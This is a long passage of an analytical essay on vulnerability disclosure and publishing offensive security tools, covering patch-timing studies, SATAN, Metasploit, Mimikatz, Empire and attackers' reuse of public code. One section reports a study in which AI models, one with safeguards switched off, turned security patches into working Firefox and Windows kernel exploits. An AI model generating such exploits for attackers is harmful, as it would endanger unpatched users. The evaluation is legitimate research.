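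That inference is reasonable, but an equal number of attacks need not mean equal harm. An attack in the first week reaches more unpatched machines than one in the tenth. Attackers may also have moved on because they had already broken into the easiest targets. Full disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws came out at the same time, which suggests that attackers take advantage of overworked defenders.

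*Prioritization to Prediction*, the first in a series of reports by the security company Kenna and the research firm Cyentia Institute, found that 23% of published vulnerabilities had exploit code and that attackers had used 2% in the wild. Flaws with exploit code were seven times as likely to be attacked as those without it. This doesn't show that the code caused the attacks, because researchers and criminals are both drawn to serious flaws in popular software. The report also found that detected exploitation rose fivefold when code came out, which is somewhat better evidence of a causal link because it concerns timing.

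Two later volumes compared flaws whose exploit code appeared before the patch with flaws whose code appeared afterwards. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) covered 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited. Exploitation began 47 days earlier when the code preceded the patch. But Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* raised the possibility that published code only helped antivirus companies write signatures and so notice the attacks earlier.

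Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* tested both this and the claim that early exploits push users to patch. It used scans of 13 million devices at nearly 500 organisations and covered flaws published from 2017 to 2020. In this data, exploitation began 98 days earlier when exploit code was published before the patch. Signatures came later for these flaws, which counts against the antivirus explanation. Organisations also took about ten days longer on average to fix them.

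This is the most direct test of whether publication makes users act, and the result is negative. It applies only to exploits released before a patch, the most aggressive form of full disclosure, and Kenna sells software for deciding what to patch first. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a public exploit frightens administrators into patching faster. In the same volume, Cyentia Institute reported a much bigger difference between products. Organisations fixed half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but took more than 900 days for SAP and Linux software. How easily a product can be updated probably affects how fast users patch far more than how its flaws become public.

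### Whether finding flaws pays at all

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla questioned whether researchers should report flaws at all. If nobody reports a flaw, only attackers who find it themselves can use it. If a researcher reports it and the vendor issues a patch, any attacker can learn of it while many users are still exposed. Reporting therefore helps only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, or if fixing flaws leaves noticeably fewer for them to find.

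Rescorla had reason to doubt that users would patch in time. In an earlier study, he had repeatedly probed web servers after the announcement of a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in July 2002. More than two thirds were still vulnerable two weeks later. He later looked at how often people had found flaws in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. If repairs were leaving fewer flaws to find, discoveries in each system should have become rarer as it aged, but the data could not rule out a constant rate.

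In the invented example, suppose users install the patch 43 days after its release, the median in Verizon's data, and attackers need 16 days to build an attack from it, as in the honeypot study. With the 45-day deadline, users lose $10,000 a day for 16 more days and $90,000 a day for the following 27. This adds $2.59 million, for a total of $3.49 million. If nobody had reported the flaw, users would have kept losing $10,000 a day and taken 349 days to lose as much. Reporting is worthwhile if the software stays in use longer than that. If no attacker had known about the flaw, users would have lost nothing without a report until an attacker found it.

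Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter answered the claim about supply in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They traced 140 reported vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD to the version in which each first appeared. The study covered seven and a half years and 15 versions. Of the flaws, 62% were "foundational", meaning they were already present when the period began. Reports of foundational flaws became significantly rarer over time, as one would expect if repairs were using up the supply. But the decline was slow, and half of the foundational flaws went unreported for at least 2.6 years.

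OpenBSD is an unusual case because its developers are known for searching old code for mistakes. Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline may reflect waning interest. Their data refutes the idea that fixing flaws never noticeably reduces how many remain, but it doesn't show that the improvement is worth the attacks that follow each patch. That depends heavily on how often attackers independently find the same flaws.

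*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* uses a game-theoretic model and reaches a conclusion close to Rescorla's. Releasing updates that reveal flaws can be the best policy only if attackers can search for zero-days with little effort. AI has made searching easier, as Chainguard's overnight discovery of the PHP flaw suggests, and this weakens Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone.

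### Patches as instructions

AI has also made it riskier to issue a patch. An update protects only the users who install it, while disclosure helps attackers work out the flaw, and Choi, Fershtman and Gandal built their economic model in *Network Security* around this fact. For years, working out the flaw took enough skill and time to give users a head start. The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread 59 days after Microsoft issued the relevant patch. According to Xiao and colleagues, Mandiant found in 2020 that attackers had needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days.

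Their own study, published in June 2026, measured how much of that head start remains. Its first experiment used 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the code in web pages. The models received the source code changes, the component's name, a severity rating and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. They had no internet access and did not see the advisory or the original bug report. Each model had three attempts per patch, first to crash the unpatched version but not the patched one, and then to turn the crash into an exploit. The exploit had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach.

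Claude Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 patches and working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Anthropic's best publicly available model in the test, Claude Opus 4.8, produced 11 crashes and two exploits with its safeguards switched off.

The second part used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, for which the models had no source code. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It then turned eight into complete exploit chains that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight chains cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 came close several times but completed none. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those.

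The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone. To take over a victim's computer, an attacker would also have to escape the browser's sandbox, which limits what a compromised page can touch. The Windows exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. The study did not test how well the models could find victims, deliver an attack or avoid detection. But the work it did test used to depend on scarce experts, and four months later the open-weight GLM-5.3 was doing similar work on Firefox.

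Even vendors that update quickly are too slow for this. The Firefox fixes were visible in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before users received them. Mozilla has since moved its smaller releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for automatically updating companies' computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines and does not force a restart until day 11.

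Once a fix is out, withholding exploit instructions, as Culp wanted, or delaying technical details for 30 days, as Project Zero does, still slows down attackers without a capable model. It does much less against attackers who have one, because the patch already contains what they need. Publishing the details therefore gives those attackers less than it once did, and it lets defenders check whether their systems are safe.

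Figures for actual attacks are less clear than the laboratory results. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports data from the security company Rapid7 on serious flaws that attackers exploited. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. The number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146. Lbath and colleagues, by contrast, saw no noticeable change over a decade of records. Rapid7 compares only two years, and its measure depends on how quickly officials add flaws to the list. Mandiant's average of minus seven days for 2025 includes many flaws that attackers exploited before any patch, without getting the idea from publication or the patch.

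Users appear to be falling behind on patching. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* found that the volume of known exploited flaws had grown 6.5-fold, while the share of critical flaws still open after seven days had increased. Qualys sells patching software and has an interest in alarming figures, but Verizon also found that the median time to patch had lengthened. Mitra and Ransbotham found that attackers gain most from publication when defenders are busy. If that is still true, full disclosure probably does more harm now than it did in their data.

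If attackers in the invented example could use a patch on the day it appears instead of 16 days later, the total cost with a 45-day deadline would rise from $3.49 million to $4.77 million. The flaw would have to go unreported for 477 days to do as much damage. AI also strengthens the case for a deadline, because it makes flaws easier to find and so raises the $10,000 a day that users lose to attackers who find the flaw themselves. The deadline still saves $225,000 compared with having none. Getting users to install the patch 13 days sooner would save $1.17 million, about five times as much.

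Pressure on vendors does little to get patches installed sooner unless the vendor also controls installation, as Mozilla and Microsoft largely do. Owners of medical devices and industrial control systems often can't update until a scheduled shutdown or until the manufacturer approves the patch. If a vendor rushes out a patch for such equipment, it may reveal the flaw to attackers months before owners can install the fix.

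## The case that public tools help defenders

There is usually no vendor to pressure when someone releases a scanner or a command-and-control framework, so people who release these tools give other reasons for doing so. They often group these reasons under the phrase "public scrutiny", which covers at least four arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Kerckhoffs's principle | A sound defence works even if attackers know all about it. Keeping attack tools secret relies on attackers' ignorance. | Secrecy about tools is no real protection |
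| Detection | Defenders recognise attacks better once they have examined the tool. Attackers will use that tool or a similar one. Defenders cannot get it any other way. | Release leads to better detection |
| Persuasion and training | A demonstration moves people who ignored a warning. Beginners learn best on real tools. Both require public tools. | Release leads to repairs and more skilled staff |
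| Fairness | Small organisations face the same attackers as large ones but cannot pay for private tools. They can use free ones. Restrictions would stop them and not the criminals. | Restriction hurts the weakest defenders |

Most of these appear together in *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a December 2019 blog post replying to Andrew Thompson's call for restraint in releasing such tools.

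### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers, one of which was that a system should stay secure even if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Armies lose equipment and clerks change sides, so the enemy will probably learn a cipher's design eventually, and replacing a whole system takes far longer than changing a key.

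Public scrutiny is a good reason to publish the design of a defence. When NIST wanted a successor to DES, it invited cryptographers everywhere to attack the candidates in public, and it chose the present standard, AES, after more than three years of this scrutiny.

An attack tool is different. Under the principle, the hospital shouldn't count on attackers lacking an exploit for its web server, but that doesn't make it harmless to give them one. A system that already meets the principle is no less secure when the exploit appears. The hospital, however, has not yet installed the patch, and for those 43 days the attackers' ignorance may be all that keeps them out, so the hospital is worse off if someone ends that ignorance early. The principle does imply that defenders should prepare for attackers who have the tool. To prepare, they need to know what it does, which is a reason to give defenders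 access but not to give it to anyone else.

Kerckhoffs's reasoning also counts against any restriction that works only if a tool never leaks. *Misconceptions* cites the Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group that published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. If the NSA could not keep its tools secret, a small security company can hardly expect to. According to the post, the leak made the world safer because vendors fixed the flaws and defenders learned to recognise the tools.

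The order of events weakens the first half of that claim. Microsoft patched the flaw used by EternalBlue, the most notorious of the tools, in March 2017, reportedly after a private warning from the NSA. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to infect more than 200,000 computers. The theft may have helped bring about the patch, since the NSA might never have warned Microsoft without it, but publishing the tool mainly helped the worm's creators.

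### SATAN

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, on 5 April 1995. It checked the machines on a network for common weaknesses, such as file systems that anyone could write to, and explained how to fix each one, but it did not break in. Farmer and Venema's *What SATAN Is* (1995) accepts that the program could be misused, but points out that intruders already had much more capable tools. Farmer and Venema also had such tools and had decided not to release them.

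Many people expected the release to cause a disaster. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026) collects some of the predictions. Donn Parker, a veteran security expert, thought the internet was about to be "completely wrecked", and a market analyst compared the release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics.

CERT/CC was calmer in *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), which it published two days before the release, based on a test version that SATAN's developers had let its staff examine. The flaws SATAN checked for were old, and CERT/CC had warned about some of them in 1991. But it judged that a free scanner anyone could use would increase the threat to sites that had not dealt with them. It also expected that people might add code for breaking in.

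Users downloaded more than 10,000 copies of SATAN within a few weeks. On 7 April, Christopher Klaus congratulated everyone on having survived in a Bugtraq message, *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995). He doubted that many intruders would bother with a program so large that it had crashed a machine with 16 megabytes of memory. His message is limited evidence, since he wrote it only two days after the release and made a competing scanner. But a month after the release, Parker also conceded that the predictions had not yet come true.

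The records for the rest of the year contain no sign of a disaster either. CERT/CC counted 2,412 incidents in 1995, 3% more than in 1994, after a 75% rise the year before. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, rebuilt the history of 4,299 incidents from CERT/CC's files and found a slight fall in 1995. But CERT/CC attributed the slowdown partly to reports going to newer response teams instead, and partly to its own staff getting better at recognising several reports as one incident. Howard found scanners in 2.6% of the incidents from 1989 to 1995, but only 18% of the records mentioned any tool.

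CERT/CC's *CERT Summary CS-95:03*, from late November 1995, describes several reports a week of intruders scanning networks with ISS, Klaus's free scanner, and does not mention SATAN. It also advises administrators to run ISS on their own networks. SATAN probably added little to what intruders could do, because they already had a free scanner they liked.

By the same reasoning, SATAN may have done little for defenders, who could also have used ISS. In late 1996 Farmer used SATAN to examine more than 2,200 websites, including those of banks, newspapers and government agencies, without asking their owners. *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (Garfinkel, 1996) reports that he rated 31% of them highly vulnerable and another 34% somewhat vulnerable. SATAN may still have improved security, since nobody had done a comparable survey before its release and many of the sites were new. But 20 months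 after administrators got a free tool that found common mistakes and explained how to correct them, those mistakes were still very common.

Pessimists Archive, in a post sponsored by the free-speech organisation FIRE, likens the panic over SATAN to the reaction to Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison is weak because SATAN only looked for flaws that others had already published, whereas Mythos Preview finds new ones and writes exploits for them. Farmer and Venema's conduct is also a poor precedent for releasing everything, since they published their scanner but kept their break-in tools to themselves.

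### Detection

H.D. Moore, who founded Metasploit, defended publishing exploits in Greenemeier's interview *Q&A* (2006), when Metasploit contained 156 of them. He said that companies that make intrusion detection systems need exploits to write reliable signatures, penetration testers need them for their work, and administrators need them to check that a patch has worked.

Moore is right that examining the actual tool helps defenders. Someone who writes a detection rule from a description has to guess what the attack looks like on the network, so the rule may miss the attack or flag harmless traffic. With the tool, they can run the attack in a lab and adjust the rule until it detects the attack.

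But a defender can do this with a privately supplied copy. *Courtney* (1995), a program that detected SATAN scans, is dated 31 March, five days before SATAN's release. Truitt's *Announcing GABRIEL* (1995) relayed news of a second free detector the day after the release. Antivirus companies have privately swapped malware samples for decades. Even Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools*, which argues against outlawing such tools, mentions "sharing samples safely" and supplying tools to ethical researchers, both of which would be possible under restricted access.

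Public release still has two advantages. Nobody knows in advance who will write the best detection, and a closed group may leave that person out. Customers can also check whether a security product catches a public tool, instead of trusting the company that sells it. *Misconceptions* argues that defenders study popular tools closely, so an intruder who uses one unchanged is more likely to get caught. However, the post admits that a modest investment in altering the tool reduces this risk, and an organisation without detection software does not benefit.

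In the Cyentia data, signatures came no sooner when exploit code appeared before the patch. Timing also matters for Moore's other two uses, checking patches and penetration testing. In August 2012, according to TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, contributors added an exploit for a flaw in Java, software then installed in millions of web browsers, before Oracle had released a patch. Administrators had no patch to check. A penetration tester could use the exploit to prove that a company was exposed, but so was nearly everyone running that version of Java, and the only remedy was to switch Java off. Both uses would have been much stronger reasons to publish once the patch was out. The exploit could still help with signatures, and because attacks had already begun, withholding it would not have kept the flaw from the criminals who had found it. Moore usually waited for a patch, with exceptions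 for slow vendors, but the Metasploit project let each contributor decide.

### Demonstrations and training

Publishing offensive tools may help security teams persuade managers to pay for repairs, mainly by giving the tools to testers who could not otherwise obtain them. A team may warn for years that the payroll system is vulnerable and get no money to repair it, then get it after breaking in and putting the managers' own salaries on a screen. This is plausible, and most people who test systems for a living have a similar story. The managers respond to seeing their own system fail, and only the tester needs a working tool to show them that.

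Vendors are a somewhat different audience, since publication can embarrass them. In July 2006 Moore published a series of flaws in web browsers. Microsoft responded quickly at first and then stopped sending progress reports. Moore said the company gave an update on the more than 90 other pending flaws only after someone posted a working exploit for one. This is one side's account of one vendor, and it describes a progress report rather than a repair. Mimikatz is a better example. Delpy's private warning had failed, but after the program became public and widely used, Microsoft changed the default and later built Credential Guard, which moves login secrets to a part of memory that the rest of Windows cannot read. It protects against a whole class of password theft, including theft by future tools.

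*Misconceptions* recounts that Delpy published the source code of Mimikatz after intelligence agents stole a copy at a conference in Russia. Once a hostile government has a tool, withholding it from the public, including defenders, protects no one from that government, but may still keep the tool from ordinary criminals.

Training requires real tools, but they rarely need to be new. A student can learn how a break-in works by using a ten-year-old exploit to attack a deliberately vulnerable practice machine. In an article for Privacy International, Eireann Leverett describes students who started encrypting their email after Leverett showed them how easily someone could forge a message. Forging email is an old trick that needs hardly any software. Examples like this justify keeping a large collection of old exploits public, as Metasploit does, but they don't help much in deciding whether to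 publish an exploit for a newly discovered flaw.

Defenders can also train against tools they never receive. *Misconceptions* praises the volunteer attackers in the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which students defend a network. The attackers keep most of their tools private so that the tools stay useful, and release pieces over time to help defenders. The post presents this as proof that professionals already use restraint when it makes sense. The example also weakens the claim that training depends on open release.

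### Small organisations

The same criminals may attack a bank and a village school, but only the bank can pay for a red team with private tools. If only vetted customers could have offensive tools, the bank would keep its access and the school would lose what little it had. *Misconceptions* argues that restrictions would not stop criminals, noting that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet ran pirated copies even though the seller vetted buyers.

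This argument assumes that the school can use the tools it gets for free, which is doubtful. *Even Hackers Deserve Usability* (Bingham, Skillen and Somayaji, 2014) assessed Metasploit and Nessus, a vulnerability scanner, from the perspective of a system administrator without much security training. It found obstacles in the interface, the configuration and the way the programs notify users. The study did not observe administrators using the programs, so it could identify where people were likely to get stuck but not how many would. Many organisations also have no cybersecurity expert to try the tools, including 35% of those in a 2018 survey of 3,160 chief information officers by the research company Gartner. A school without a chief information officer is unlikely to be better staffed.

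The school can still benefit indirectly, because a local consultant who pays nothing for tools can charge less for a test. Free tools also helped many consultants learn the trade. This is probably the best version of the fairness argument, because it only requires that somebody nearby can use the tool. It would justify cheap access for small consultancies, which an open release provides automatically but a vetting scheme would have to arrange.

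Some help for defenders does not require giving out tools. The US agency CISA scans American organisations' internet-facing systems for free and sends them a list of known flaws, so a school can find out what to repair without learning to use a scanner. But a service like this can find only flaws that are visible from outside, and it depends on government funding. An organisation that wants to know what an intruder could do after getting in still needs a tester with the right tools.

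Free tools also put their users at risk. CERT/CC's *SATAN Vulnerability* warned of a password-disclosure flaw in SATAN itself and of altered copies in circulation, and told administrators how to check that their copy was genuine. The small organisations in the fairness argument often have no expert who would know to do this.

### What practitioners think

Several researchers have asked practitioners about dual-use tools, which serve both defence and attack. Silic and Back (2013), in *Information Security and Open Source Dual Use Security Software*, interviewed six security professionals and eight programmers about Nmap, a free program that maps the computers and services on a network. They also looked up the public profiles of 20 randomly chosen Nmap contributors, 15 of whom described themselves as hackers. Programmers often use that word just to mean an enthusiast, and one profile quoted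 in the study reads "FOSS hacker", where FOSS refers to free software.

The security professionals generally trusted such tools, though they admitted that nobody could check millions of lines of code. Several said that large organisations ban them. If that is common, free tools matter most to smaller organisations, which is a premise of the fairness argument. But the study covers a single tool and mainly examines whether users can trust the people who write it, not whether publishing it does more good than harm.

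Silic came closer to answering that question in *Dual-use open source security software in organizations* (2013), which compared three independent sources of data. It concluded that these tools are a powerful defence, but that their ease of use also makes break-ins easier. Silic thought the balance within an organisation depended mostly on its staff's awareness of security. This is sensible, but it leaves open which effect is larger.

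Kaitlyn DeValk, Michelle Mazurek and colleagues at the University of Maryland presented *Industry Perspectives on Offensive Security Tooling* at the 2022 Workshop on Security Information Workers. They wrote it because they thought the most extreme opinions got the most attention online, and they wanted to learn what professionals without a public following believed.

Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026), in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, interviewed 16 people who write proof-of-concept exploits. They found that vendors' behaviour often changed developers' publication plans, and that developers reasoned in ways that placed responsibility for misuse on others. The team recruited through social media, conferences and personal contacts, and all 16 participants were men. Such interviews are good evidence of why people publish exploits, but not of what happens to strangers' computers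 afterwards.

Larger studies of security professionals would not settle whether public tools do more good than harm. A penetration tester sees the weaknesses that a public tool helped to repair, while someone who investigates break-ins sees the victims of attacks that used the same tool. Neither can see the attacks that a repair prevented, or know whether an intruder would otherwise have used another tool. Organisations with no security staff, which may suffer most, seldom appear in these studies. Many participants earn their living with the tools, so they have relevant experience but also a reason to want the tools to stay available. To estimate the net effect, researchers would have to compare outcomes for defenders and victims after developers released some tools with outcomes when developers kept similar tools private. In 2020, *Advanced Pasta Threat*, Intezer's study of malware that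 borrows from open-source tools, stated that very little evidence existed for either side.

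## The case that public tools help attackers more

*Misconceptions* replies to an essay by Andrew Thompson, who worked for FireEye, a security company that investigated break-ins for its customers and owned Mandiant at the time. Thompson did not object to offensive testing itself. Miessler's *Comparing offensive security tooling and gun control* quotes a tweet in which Thompson accepted that offensive tools serve security but wrote that releasing them on the public internet "is not the best way to do it". He was blunter in his essay, where he saw "no viable justification" for unrestricted release.

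Thompson treated a threat as a combination of motive, opportunity and capability. He argued that a newly found vulnerability gives criminals an opportunity, and that turning it into a working tool gives them a capability. *Misconceptions* objects that knowing about a vulnerability is already a capability, and that the opportunity is the badly secured system, which its owner can fix. Thompson's main point holds under either set of definitions, because somebody who could not have written the tool can do more after downloading it. He also doubted that owners could fix everything the tools exploit, because legitimate users need some of the same functions.

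daniel-infosec, in *Adding to the Dialogue*, defends Thompson against the replies he got on Twitter. The argument needs five premises, and all but the last are empirical.

| Premise | What could test it |
|---|---|
| Attackers use publicly released tools | Records of intrusions and malware |
| Attackers have limited money and time, so a free tool lets them do more | Comparing what they do with the tool and without it |
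| Most defenders cannot respond before attackers start using the tool | Measuring how fast organisations add detection and repairs |
| Defenders could get most of the benefit from a narrower release | Trying one |
| People who release a tool should count the harm that others foreseeably do with it | Nothing, because this is a moral judgement |

Thompson agreed that whoever commits a crime is to blame for it. The moral premise is only that authors should weigh likely misuse before they publish. He also did not want to restrict every tool. daniel-infosec describes a range of tool types that Thompson thought people could consider restricting.

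Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer at Mandiant, makes a similar case in *Security community tools help intruders*. He starts from the defenders' motto of making intrusions more expensive, and argues that public tools make them cheaper because researchers have already paid for the development. He accepts that a tester may use a new tool on a client's network and the client may then repair the weakness, but says intruders also use the tool against other organisations, which learn about it while cleaning up, if they notice at all. He doesn't estimate which of these happens more often.

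Bejtlich adds that public tools make it harder to tell who carried out an attack. Finding a program on a victim's machine points to a particular group if only that group uses it, but not if anyone can download it. Public tools also spread techniques to attackers with different targets. A few spy agencies with a new method might use it against ministries and arms companies, while criminals who get it from a public tool will use it on anyone who might pay.

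Bejtlich could accept most of the arguments for publication and still believe that it does some harm. He sees little point in asking researchers to keep their tools private, and instead asks them to publish detection rules and countermeasures alongside them. He was harsher in a comment on the newsletter Venture in Security, writing that offensive tools benefit only the "security one percent" and currently do more harm than good.

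### What attackers copy

In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, tried to find out which attackers use which public tools. Many of these tools are libraries, pieces of code that programmers build into larger programs, and reports on attacks often omit them. *The OST map* describes how Litvak compiled each library with many combinations of settings, because different settings can produce different machine code from the same source code, and then searched a database of millions of malware samples for the resulting patterns.

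According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), Litvak checked 80 projects against thousands of samples that security companies had already linked to particular groups. He added 29 script-based tools, relying on those companies' reports, for a total of 109. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the total as 129. Both articles name the projects that attackers used most.

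| Kind of code | What it does for an intruder | Most used projects |
|---|---|---|
| Memory injection | Runs a program without saving a file that antivirus software would scan | ReflectiveDllInjection, then MemoryModule |
| Remote access | Controls a compromised machine from a distance | Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar |
| Lateral movement | Gets from one machine to others on the same network | Mimikatz |
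| User Account Control bypass | Gains administrator rights without the usual Windows prompt | UACME, or Win7Elevate among Asian groups |

Public projects for stealing credentials were unpopular with attackers, not counting Mimikatz, which Litvak classed under lateral movement. He thought this was because criminals could get better tools on underground forums. If he is right, attackers compare free code with the alternatives, so the code they do adopt probably has some benefit for them. But it also means that an underground market can supply a tool when nobody publishes one.

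Litvak sorted attackers by how they handled the code. The least skilled pasted it in without understanding it and often left telltale text behind. A middle group, mostly criminals, adapted it. The most skilled, many working for governments, built it into their own toolsets or used public frameworks subtly. Turla, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence, used Metasploit for the initial break-in. If the attempt failed, investigators found only traces of a program that anyone could have used, which supports Bejtlich's point about attribution.

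The same copying also helped Intezer detect attacks. In June 2020 it searched for programs containing MemoryModule and found samples from Lazarus, a North Korean group, that almost no antivirus product had recognised. So using a public code library can hide who an attacker is but also make the attack easier to detect, at least for a company that knows how to search for the library's code.

Litvak also noticed that attackers seldom used tools that took understanding to operate, even powerful ones. He therefore recommended that authors make their tools more complicated, but this would also shut out the school administrator in the fairness argument, who already struggles with Metasploit. He also suggested that authors put unusual values into their code to make it easy to recognise, which would not burden defenders. For example, Mimikatz can forge the tickets that prove a user's identity on Windows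 networks. Its forged tickets are valid for ten years by default, while genuine ones normally last ten hours. A careful attacker will change the default, but those who just paste the code probably won't.

His database probably overstates how much attackers rely on public tools, because it contains only malware that somebody caught, and public code is easier to recognise than private code. It also doesn't measure how many intrusions involved those tools.

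*Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States*, a study by Hilt and Zahravi for the security company Trend Micro, lists more than a dozen open-source tools that state groups have used, including Empire, Mimikatz, Metasploit and the control framework Sliver. Some attackers use a tool unchanged, while others cut it down and disguise it, or read its code for ideas and write their own version.

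Public code can save attackers a lot of work, as one of the study's examples shows. In early 2023 a suspected Russian group sent fake job offers to people in the cryptocurrency business. Elastic, which makes security software, had published an article on how an intruder could cripple antivirus programs, and someone had written a proof of concept based on it. The group trimmed that code and used it to disable Microsoft Defender. It loaded the code with one public tool, ran the final stage with another, and stole the data with a modified public program called Stealerium.

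Hilt and Zahravi also counted new projects on GitHub. Those labelled "post-exploitation" rose from 147 in 2018 to 255 in 2023, and those for stealing information rose from 396 to 1,767. GitHub's total number of users roughly tripled over those years, so only the information-stealing projects grew faster than the site. Hilt and Zahravi also counted projects regardless of whether anyone had used them in an attack.

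Data on attackers' servers give a rough idea of how common public tools were. In a 2020 sample of more than 10,000 control servers and at least 80 malware families, Recorded Future, a company that tracks such servers, found that open-source and commercial tools dominated the most common types, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. Unaltered copies of Cobalt Strike made up 13.5%, and Metasploit and PupyRAT were the leading open-source programs. Some of these servers may have belonged to authorised testers, and the 13.5% excludes altered copies. Cobalt Strike's Beacon has since become much rarer in Mandiant's investigations, so the 2020 figures are a poor guide to which tools attackers use now.

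The evidence that attackers use public tools is strong, but there is much less evidence that most defenders cannot keep up. At a conference in December 2017, researchers presented process doppelgänging, a way of disguising malware as a legitimate program. Versions of it soon appeared on GitHub, and by April 2018 the ransomware SynAck was using it. Few organisations could have prepared by themselves in four months, although an antivirus company could have done it for them. daniel-infosec believes that the vast majority of companies can barely meet basic security requirements, but admits that this is based on personal experience and proposes a survey to check it.

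Miessler favours releasing more tools if defenders can learn something useful from them. He is willing to discuss controls if a tool is too good to defend against, or if its victims have nobody who could act on the lesson. These two situations call for different remedies, because sharing detection rules may help against the first kind of tool once somebody works out how to detect it, but does little for a company with nobody to install them.

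### Mimikatz and Empire

Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz in May 2011, and within months an intruder had used it against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites. IBM's Patrick Fussell writes that state hackers were routinely using it almost immediately. Microsoft didn't change the default setting that Mimikatz exploited until Windows 8.1, in October 2013, and it gave owners of older versions a way to make the same change the following year. Attackers could use the tool for at least two years before the main fix, and for longer on old machines.

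In June 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, a destructive worm disguised as ransomware. It used EternalBlue to break into unpatched machines and code derived from Mimikatz to steal passwords that let it log in to patched ones. The US government put the damage at about $10 billion.

NotPetya, probably the most harmful use of Mimikatz, is weak evidence against publishing the program, because the Russian military hackers behind it could almost certainly have written their own password stealer, and other public ones existed. Mandiant's 2013 report on APT1, a Chinese military unit, listed Mimikatz as one of several public programs the unit used to steal passwords. Less skilled intruders had more to gain from Mimikatz, because it recovered passwords in plain text while many older tools produced only scrambled versions.

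PowerShell is a command language built into Windows that administrators use to manage many machines at once. Removing it would make their work much harder, so it is the kind of function Thompson meant when he doubted that owners could fix everything. In August 2015 the penetration testers Will Schroeder, Justin Warner and Matt Nelson released Empire, a framework that used PowerShell to control compromised machines while running largely in memory. They wanted defenders to take such attacks seriously. In October 2018 the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand named Empire and Mimikatz among five public tools they had seen in recent incidents.

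Empire's developers stopped work on it in the summer of 2019, saying the tool had done its job because defenders now knew about the danger and could record PowerShell activity. The security company BC Security then took over the code and began updating it. Miessler quotes a prediction that state groups, malware authors and red teams would all keep using Empire. Bejtlich asked why anyone would improve a tool while openly expecting criminals to use it. The researcher Amit Serper answered that without Empire, state groups would build something unknown to defenders, as they often do already.

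Serper's answer is reasonable for state groups but doesn't address criminals. Bejtlich's question is harder to answer for an update than for the original release. By its creators' account, Empire had already raised awareness of the threat, so a new version could add little there. It could still help red teams imitate current attacks. But an abandoned tool gradually stops working on new systems and becomes easier to detect, and each update restores some of its usefulness to attackers.

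### From use to added harm

These histories show how often attackers used the tools, but not how many attacks would have failed or never happened without them. An intruder who uses Empire might otherwise have used another free framework, bought one, written one, or given up. Only giving up would have prevented the intrusion, though buying a framework takes money and writing one takes time. Bejtlich himself says that investigators cannot tell whether a leading group put its own tool aside for a public one or never had its own.

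Attackers' use of Cobalt Strike's Beacon has declined. Intruders used something else in nearly all the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, so they could evidently manage without it. But their replacements may have been free too, in which case the decline is weak evidence of what would happen if nobody published such tools.

Counting uses of public tools can also understate the harm. An attacker who reads a public project and writes a new program from the idea leaves no copied code to find. The count also omits attacks that a group can afford only because it saved money on software.

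The main reply to Thompson is that attackers would have had the capability anyway. Researchers have some evidence on this for individual flaws, because they can check how often two people find the same one independently. A published exploit helps attackers more when such rediscovery is rare.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group of exploit developers. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws the group was keeping secret. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years of data. An exploit and its underlying flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public.

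*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates of rediscovery among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities reported to the makers of widely used software. It counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw, and the overall rate was 12.7%.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | Not broken out here | 14% |
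| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | About 3.5% |

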